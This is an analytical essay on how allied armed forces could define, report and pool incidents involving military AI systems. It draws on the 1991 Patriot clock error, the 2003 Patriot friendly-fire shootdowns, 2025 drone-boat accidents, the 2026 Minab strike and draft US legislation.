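# Reporting and Sharing Unexpected Behaviour in Military AI Systems

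## Military AI systems and their expected limits

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer vehicles, find and rank targets, plan operations and draft documents. Testers try each system under certain conditions, and officials approve it for certain uses. Sometimes the system then does something that neither group foresaw, such as labelling a fishing boat as a warship or giving a staff officer a fluent summary of an order that nobody issued. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or acts outside the limits of its testing and approval, though legal definitions vary. Incident reporting means recording such events, investigating them and passing the findings to others who run the same equipment. Airlines and nuclear plants have done this for decades. Armed forces have a particular reason to do it for AI, because a few companies now supply the same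 software to several allied states, and a fault that one state discovers may also be present in the others' systems.

### Systems in use in 2026

Weapons and vehicles with autonomous functions are the most familiar kind of military AI. The main American policy on them is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has picked out, although software may find, track and steer towards the target. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how people use it. For example, a missile that homes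 by itself after launch qualifies if its crew rely on procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will meet only the intended target.

One vehicle of this kind is Sea Hunter, a prototype submarine-hunting ship that can cross open sea for months without a crew. The US Navy was testing it in 2023, when the Arms Control Association wrote about the new directive. The Pentagon now wants far more uncrewed machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with a first working capability by October 1, 2027.

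Decision-support tools combine sensor feeds, intelligence and planning data to help staff make decisions, and do not fire weapons themselves. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that US regional commands were already using it heavily when NATO bought its own version on March 25, 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists the purposes of the purchase as targeting, battlefield awareness, planning, faster decisions and combining intelligence. A year later, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that NATO was rolling Maven out in "all of our operational headquarters".

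General-purpose language models are the newest kind of military AI. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they will attempt almost any written request. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) recounted that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that build the most capable models. In December it introduced GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform meant for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put commercial models on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) listed the companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover networks for secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most highly classified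 systems (Impact Level 7). Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not on the list.

These kinds of system can be part of one another. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, a decision-support tool, and targeting is one of the uses of such tools. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons but not to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets to a person would seem to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for closing that gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that commands a munition and can select and engage targets by itself.

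### The expected envelope

The expected envelope of an AI system is the set of missions, environments, inputs and behaviours for which it has been tested and approved. It is similar to an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads within which the aircraft flies safely. The envelope for an uncrewed patrol boat might cover open water, moderate seas, a working satellite link and vessels longer than ten metres, and require the boat to report every contact and approach none.

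Testers of an American autonomous weapon must put it through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and analyse any "unanticipated emergent behavior". Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they verify that trials have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that somebody will monitor for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could lead to failures. Commanders must then use the weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval, and their own orders may narrow its use further.

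The directive comes closest to defining an envelope in its rules for modified weapons. A variant needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved before, but the directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. Many weapons also never reach this review. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary acquisition channels, as do supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects, not people. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review altogether. No single document sets out a weapon's envelope, so an investigator would have to piece the limits together from the approval, the test reports, the training material, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement in force that day.

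Software that is not a weapon probably has less documentation of its expected limits. The companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use" of their models, which sets a legal limit but doesn't specify which tasks a model does well. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them, but general-purpose models are attractive because they have no fixed use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods of testing.

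The operating limits of a learned system are hard to state, even with good documentation. An engineer can usually work out the limits of conventional software from its design. For example, the rule that a torpedo must not arm within a certain distance of its own ship is written down, and other engineers can read it. Developers of a learned system instead adjust millions or billions of numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, so the limits of good performance depend on what those examples covered. A classifier trained on pictures from clear days in northern waters may do badly in tropical haze. It may also give no sign of trouble, since it produces a label and a score either way and the picture will look ordinary to a sailor.

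Some environments are harder to describe and test for than others. In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an officer who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, contrasts the sky, which is sparse and predictable, with a street in a city at war, where a figure in a second-floor window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos concludes that AI cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, however much data it has. That is a prediction, and many in defence disagree with it. But it does seem right that a street takes far more words to describe than the sky, and that testers will miss more of its conditions.

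A learned system also makes some mistakes inside its envelope. If a classifier labelled 97 of every 100 vessels correctly during trials, testers would expect three wrong labels per hundred at sea, and ten would be a warning. The envelope therefore has to include an error rate as well as a list of conditions, and a single wrong label may not show whether anything has changed.

Changes to the software move the boundary again. Under Directive 3000.09, testers look for new "operating states" and new transitions between states after a change. That suits a vehicle with a few modes, such as search, track and return, but a language model accepts any text, so testers can only sample what it might do. Its developer may also replace it with a newer version that handles old tasks differently. The White House memorandum partly addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that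 no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define a material change.

Approval therefore depends on an estimate of how a system will behave. Scharre (2023), in notes for the Center for a New American Security on the directive, pointed out that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as intended, where the 2012 text used "ensure". Scharre called the new wording softer. It is also more realistic for a statistical system, because testing cannot guarantee how such a system will behave.

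The directive is due to change. The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public yet. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risk to American troops and allies from a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked in particular what would offset any change that shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Once the directive changes, a report of an event in 2027 may need checking against different rules from those under which officials approved the weapon.

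### Why a system went wrong

Suppose the software on a patrol vessel labels a fishing boat as a missile boat. The crew prepares to fire, but a lookout spots the nets in time. This is a near miss, an event that did no harm but could have if things had gone slightly differently. The message to headquarters is "AI misidentified vessel", which would fit at least four different sequences of events.

The system may have malfunctioned, for example because a camera had slipped out of line or an update had corrupted a file. Or every part may have worked as built but in the wrong conditions, because the ship had moved to waters whose fishing boats looked like nothing in the training data. In the memorandum's terms, "reliability" is performance under given conditions, while "robustness" includes holding up outside the intended ones, so this classifier could be very reliable but not very robust. Human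 misuse is another possibility, if the software offered its label as a hint for an officer to check and the officer skipped the check. Finally, an enemy may have interfered, by broadcasting a false identity for the fishing boat or by tampering with the software months before.

These causes need very different remedies. A malfunction requires a repair, and perhaps a search for the same defect on other ships. Use in the wrong conditions requires new training data or a narrower approval, and misuse requires better training for operators or a clearer screen. Interference requires a countermeasure, and possibly secrecy about how well the interference worked. Yet the Department of Defense calls all of these "failure". Its definition includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This breadth makes sense for designers,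 who aim to prevent unintended attacks whatever their cause. But other ships can do little with a report that records only a "failure", because it does not identify which remedy is needed.

Real events often have a mixture of causes. The title of Ramos's essay refers to a firefight in August 2009, in which radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI took part, and Ramos accepted responsibility at once. If a learned classifier had taken the snipers' place, the same event could have been recorded as an officer's mistake, a classifier's mistake, or a classifier operating far from its training conditions. Apparent misuse can also begin with the designer. The Pentagon's definition lists "faulty human-machine interaction"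 separately from human error, and an officer who misreads a cluttered display falls somewhere between the two.

### The parties to an incident

Sorting out such a mixture takes evidence that no single party holds. The operator knows what was on the screen and what happened next. The operator's unit knows the orders, the place, the weather, and whether people had gradually begun using the system for a job it wasn't meant to do. The programme office, the government body that buys and looks after the system, would normally have the test results and the terms of approval. One such body dates from July 2026. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a single director oversees the development, purchase, fielding and upkeep of most of the Pentagon's smaller drones, uncrewed vessels and ground robots.

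Two companies outside government are often involved in a military AI system. The contractor builds the system, and the model developer trains the AI model inside it. When Claude was used in the Maven toolkit, Palantir was the contractor and Anthropic was the model developer. A contractor can usually examine the software around the model, but probably only the developer knows in detail what went into the training. The companies and the military unit using the system also have different interests, because a finding of misuse suits both companies while a finding of malfunction suits the unit.

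An ally may run the same product in another headquarters, bought through another procurement agency, and may have seen the same odd output a month earlier. A fault that appears in many places because they share a component is called a common-cause failure, and a shared AI model is such a component. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC in May 2026 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported. Using several suppliers reduces the danger of common-cause failure, but it also means using several models, each with its own envelope and developer.

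Allies use different words to describe human control. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who approves a machine's suggestion after a two-second glance might meet one of these standards and breach another, so two allies could disagree about whether there was anything to report.

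Before these parties can usefully discuss an event, they have to agree on which system and model version were running and which operating envelope applied at the time. They need an account of what the system did, separate from any theory of why it did it. They also need common names for the possible causes and a decision about who may see this information. How much of this could a shared reporting standard settle in advance, and how much would the parties still be unable to agree on or share for legal, commercial or political reasons?

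## Past failures and the case for pooling reports

Armed forces publish little about failures of their AI systems, and the best-documented cases involve the Patriot, an older American air-defence system that several allies also operate. Its computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can run largely automatically. The system predates modern AI, and engineers wrote its rules by hand. Investigators have publicly described in detail how it failed in two wars, and both times an ally had information that helped explain the failure.

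### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that another 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot missile was fired. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit, was guarding the air base, but its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, explains why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

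When a Patriot's radar picks up something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and ignores everything outside an area around that position, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last sighting. The system's clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost about 95 billionths of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.3433 seconds.

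A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, but GAO's figures for the exact distance are inconsistent. The report's text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which means a shift of 576 metres after 100 hours. The table in the appendix lists a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO did not explain the difference, but whoever compiled the table may have assumed a faster missile.

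| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

The disagreement does not matter much, because the estimate of when the system would fail came from a measurement. Israeli data showed the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot project officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit was about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

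The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place for days and faced targets two and a half times as fast. Both differences made the error larger.

The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data on February 11, two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in recorder. Israeli commanders attached portable ones and passed on what they found, but American commanders declined to attach them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The US Army therefore had no such recordings of its own.

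Project officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on February 16. But they thought the Israeli experience was unusual, and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They never used the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but they did not specify how many hours was too long. Arranging wartime transport took several more days, and the software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud attack there.

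Restarting the Patriot was a much faster remedy. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the error small. The battery would then have had a chance of an interception, though not a guarantee. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, later noted that the Scuds of 1991 broke up in flight, which made them harder to hit.

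The exchange between allies partly worked in the Dhahran case. Israel recorded the fault, and the right American office heard about it in time. But the office misjudged who else was exposed and sent a warning too vague to act on. A larger pool of reports would have helped only if it had included the running times of American batteries, which would have shown that the Israeli case was not unusual.

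### The shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The American Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence and fired.

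The inquiry found many contributing factors. Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, rather than only those Iraq might possess, and the Tornado met those criteria as it descended to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system". If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

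The classifier worked as its programmers intended, but in conditions it was poorly suited to. Investigators needed evidence from both countries to establish this. The British had the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder, and the Americans had the battery and its crew. The two militaries ran parallel investigations and shared information openly, and the British board acknowledged that it could not have built such an accurate picture otherwise. In other cases, allies have refused each other evidence. Even willing allies run into practical problems. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists American technical data in an incompatible format among the causes of delay in British friendly-fire inquiries.

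On April 2, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (UPI, *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, 2004). In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar.

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. An analyst matching reports by the system's label would have put the two shootdowns in different files, even though in both cases a Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile.

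The board also explained why such a rare error was likely to happen somewhere. About 60 Patriot units took part, 22 of them from four other coalition nations, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft. If every unit could have met every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. If the chance of a fatal mistake in each had been one in a million, two or three fatal mistakes would have been expected, and a trial with 10,000 encounters would have had only a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

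Even a well-known fault could go unfixed, so rarity was not the only obstacle. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. More reports of a fault everyone already knew about would probably have changed little. The board judged the Patriot a substantial success overall, with all nine threatening Iraqi missiles engaged and at least eight stopped, but it still wanted operators to have more control over the system's main actions.

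Friendly fire between allies remains possible with newer equipment. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). There is no sign that AI was involved. The evidence from this near miss was split between two states, as it had been in Kuwait.

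### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Much less is public about newer systems. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. Weeks earlier, another autonomous vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but was rescued.

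The best available explanation comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both accidents involved both software failures and human error, including communication problems between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Saronic and BlackSea built the boats, and L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels in the programme. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, though nobody has said publicly that L3Harris's software caused either accident. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

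*US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, classifies these events as AI incidents because the boats navigate and make decisions by themselves. The classification may be right, but no public evidence shows whether a learned component was at fault. A lost message between two conventional programs could also leave a boat drifting or send one off at speed.

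Some of the evidence from Ukraine comes from wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, missed its propane tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays a New York Times account of the investigation. Ukrainian specialists found a small Nvidia computer in the debris but no antenna, and concluded that software on board had chosen the target. This appears to be the first documented case of its kind in the war. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but it does not show why the drone missed. The cause could have been a recognition error, a steering error or a gust of wind. Only the Russian side would know which tests the drone had passed.

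In the deadliest and most disputed recent case, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. In March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and other newspapers.

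Accounts of AI's part have changed over time. American forces used it in the campaign, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Maven Smart System, the decision-support tool that NATO has also bought, helped identify the most important targets. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause of the error. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and others who blamed human analysts. In this account, the site had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, and people had missed changes in satellite images, such as new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti added that AI might well have caught the mistake.

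In September, however, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, alongside poor intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises that report under a headline that goes further than the findings it describes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved. Advisers to the defence secretary reportedly planned to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections (IBTimes UK, *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike*, 2026).

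These accounts could all be partly true. Old data could have marked the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have ranked that base highly, and the people who approved the strike could have checked less because the tool seemed thorough. Maven would then have worked as its builders intended, but with bad information. That would be a serious failure of the targeting process as a whole, but it would not prove that an AI system acted outside its expected range of behaviour.

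An analyst questioned the assessment of the Minab site as early as 2019, according to public reporting cited in a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). News reports give two explanations for why this made no difference. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blames a missed note and computer systems that did not exchange data. CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that people bypassed them for "expediency". A common format for reports would help with missed notes and unconnected systems, but it would do very little to stop people from bypassing warnings.

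Even a count of civilian deaths is weak evidence of what a targeting tool did. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied the early use of Maven's technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the technology arrived, but the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, so the rise alone does not show that the technology caused it.

### What five allies would see together

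Dhahran and the 2003 shootdowns suggest that one state may run a system for a long time without encountering a rare fault. Pooling reports should help states find such faults sooner. A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much sooner.

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 operating hours, and five allies each run the system for 2,000 hours a year. Each ally should then expect the fault 0.2 times a year, and the five together should expect it once. If faults occur at random and at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing at least one when *m* are expected is 1 − e^(−m). For a single ally, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18% a year.

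| Reports available | Events expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally alone | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Five allies, all reports matched | 1.0 | 63% | 26% |
| Five allies, half the reports unmatchable | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |

The last column matters because people can easily explain away a single odd event by blaming a tired operator or a dirty sensor. A second event of the same kind in another country makes those explanations less convincing. On average, an ally working alone would wait ten years for its second event, while the pool would wait two years.

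The bottom row assumes that half the events carry labels nobody can match, as might have happened with the two Patriot shootdowns. The chance of two recognisable reports then falls from 26% to 9%. If the five allies shared nothing but each kept perfect records, the chance that at least one of them would see the fault twice would be about 8.5%. On these numbers, a pool with poor labels loses nearly all of its advantage in spotting repeats, though all five allies would still be more likely to learn of a first event.

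The calculation assumes that every ally meets the fault at the same rate, but Dhahran is a clear counterexample. A crew that restarted its Patriot every few hours would never have seen the clock error, however many hours it ran the system in total. If only one ally works in the conditions that trigger a fault, it has all of the group's expected events. The pool's chances are still 63% and 26%, but that ally would have had the same chances alone. The others gain a warning about conditions they have not yet met, which is roughly what Israel gave the US Army.

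It also assumes that events are independent. In practice they may cluster, because a storm or jammer that triggers one failure can trigger another an hour later. If events always came in pairs, the five allies' chance of seeing at least one would fall from 63% to 39%, while their chance of seeing at least two would rise from 26% to 39%. But two reports from the same storm are weaker evidence of a general fault than two from different seas, so that rise overstates the gain in evidence.

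The assumption that everyone runs the same version is probably the least realistic for modern software. The US Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict, and a language model is easier to replace. If two of the five allies had a version without the fault, the chance of at least one event would fall to 45% and the chance of at least two to 12%. An analyst who didn't know about the difference might also count those two allies' hours without an event as evidence that the fault was rare.

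Finally, the top two rows assume that operators notice and report every event. Missed events have the same effect as unmatchable labels, so if crews noticed only half of all events, the pool would again be down to 39% and 9%. Labels that are too broad create the opposite danger. They would match events with nothing in common, and unrelated "failures" from five countries could easily look like a pattern.

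Even in the weaker versions, pooling still reveals more than one ally would see alone, unless that ally already has all the relevant experience. But the calculation covers only the discovery of a fault, and in the cases above things often went wrong after that. The US Army knew about the clock error before Dhahran and about the poor IFF before 2003. The American nuclear industry similarly had warnings before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For faults like those, a pool is useful only if its reports reach the people at risk with instructions on what to do.

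### One model in several armed forces

When two militaries use the same AI model, each can learn from the other's reports. But they are also both exposed to common-cause failure, where a single fault makes both systems fail, so using a second system as a check no longer gives the usual protection.

Suppose an American and an allied ship compare results on the same vessel, and each ship's classifier mislabels three vessels in every hundred. If the classifiers make errors independently, both will be wrong about 9 times in 10,000. If both contain the same model and receive similar pictures, they will tend to be wrong about the same vessels, and the figure could approach 300 in 10,000. If only a third of each classifier's errors come from a shared component, both will still be wrong about 100 times in 10,000, eleven times the independent rate. These shared errors are dangerous because two officers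 who see the same wrong label on two screens will naturally treat it as confirmation.

An enemy can also exploit this, because a decoy or painted pattern that fools the model on one ally's ship may well fool it on the others'. The random-event calculation does not apply to this kind of fault. The enemy will repeat whatever worked, so the first report is far more valuable than the second.

How a pool of reports can help also depends on when a common-cause failure reaches each country. A hidden fault with a rare trigger, like the one in the Patriot's clock, may appear in one country weeks before it harms another, which leaves time for a warning. If a bad update reaches every ally on the same morning, a warning would come too late, but reports could still show that five seemingly separate breakdowns began with the same update. Without that information, each state might search for a local cause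 or suspect an attack.

Pooling reports from users of different models can also help investigators find the cause of a problem. If two allies patrol the same waters with different classifiers and only one has trouble with fishing boats, the cause is probably the model or its settings. If both have trouble, investigators might look first at the cameras, the weather or a shared source of data. But splitting use among several suppliers' models means each model gets fewer hours of use, so its own rare faults take longer to show up.

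The shared component can be data rather than a model. If old intelligence records caused the error at Minab, an ally with entirely different software could have made the same mistake by drawing on the same target list. Conversely, two headquarters that both use Maven may run it with different databases or language models, so a report from one may not apply to the other.

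## What counts as an AI incident

Pooled reports are useful only if the allies report the same kinds of event, but existing definitions of an AI incident differ considerably. Some require harm to somebody or something. Others include any event in which a system goes outside the limits that officials approved. If a drone boat strays five kilometres outside its patrol area and returns without touching anything, that is an incident only under the second kind of definition, and only if the boundary of the patrol area was written down.

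Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which a subcommittee released in draft in May 2026, combines both approaches. Its "covered AI incident" is an event that meets any one of four clauses:

- The AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails.
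- It materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The full House committee kept the reporting programme in the bill it passed in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

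The House draft takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The statute does not require a system to have learned from data, so even the Patriot's hand-written rules would arguably count. Under this definition, for example, nobody would have had to establish whether a learned component was at fault before reporting the 2025 drone boat accidents.

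### Harm

The OECD spent more than 18 months working out civilian definitions with outside experts. Its page *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) adds a "serious AI incident", which involves a worse harm such as a death, and an "AI disaster", which may overwhelm a society's ability to cope.

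These terms fit war badly. The OECD does not require the harm to be unintended, so, read literally, its definition of a serious AI incident includes an AI-guided missile killing the enemy soldier its crew aimed at. Its list of harms also omits mission failure. If a planning tool sent a supply convoy up the wrong valley and everyone came back unhurt, the OECD's definition would probably not apply, while the House draft could count the detour as operational harm. The OECD lets governments decide which incidents and hazards to cover, so an armed force could restrict the definition to unintended harm, but its figures would then not be comparable with those of civilian agencies.

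The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 uses a narrower term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This wording dates from January 2023, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed that version in August 2026. The directive uses the term mainly to set a design standard, which requires designers to reduce the chance of such engagements to an acceptable level.

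The word "intend" is ambiguous when people misidentify their target. The Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 meant to destroy the object on their screen, but not a British aircraft. Most people would call that an unintended engagement, and the drafters surely meant to include it. Minab is harder to classify, because the officers who approved the strike may have deliberately chosen that building from an outdated list. A reporting rule could avoid this problem if it were based on what the target turned out to be, regardless of what anyone believed at the time.

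The definitions also differ on causation. The House draft applies when an AI system "causes" harm, whereas the OECD definition also covers indirect effects. If an officer acts on a bad recommendation and harm results, the software has indirectly led to that harm, but a lawyer could argue that the officer caused it. This could matter for almost every decision-support tool, because a person always takes the final action.

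### Approved limits

An envelope-based definition can include events that turned out well. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that could apparently carry out a whole attack by itself. In practice an operator must approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If a software fault let an Altius destroy an enemy tank without that approval, the target would be legitimate and there might be no unintended harm, but the same fault could later lead the drone to attack a school bus. The House draft would cover the tank strike because the drone acted outside its approved guardrails.

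The draft doesn't define "guardrails", which could mean only technical blocks, such as a coded boundary that stops a boat, or any limit in an approval document. The broader meaning fits the phrase "legal, or mission guardrails" better. It also covers a classifier that works perfectly but is used outside its approved waters.

The broader reading requires someone to document the system's limits before the event. Otherwise the unit and the contractor will each describe those limits afterwards to suit themselves. A definition based only on operating limits might have missed the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, because nobody had given its users a limit on running time. The House draft's performance clause would probably have covered the error, since the Israeli recordings showed a loss of accuracy.

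Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require much of the missing documentation. It applies to "high-consequence" uses, which include autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations. Before deploying AI for such a use, the Pentagon would have to document the intended missions, environments and targets or decisions, along with known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. That record would be close to a written operating envelope, but the bill's list of incidents has no entry for going outside it, apart from a mention of "unauthorized autonomous action".

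The House draft has the opposite gap, because Section 1501 counts departures from approved limits as incidents but does not require anyone to record those limits. Section 1513 would partly make up for this by having the Pentagon write new rules on approval, testing and auditing for autonomous weapons and for software that influences the use of force. An AI office assistant on GenAI.mil would probably remain undocumented under either bill.

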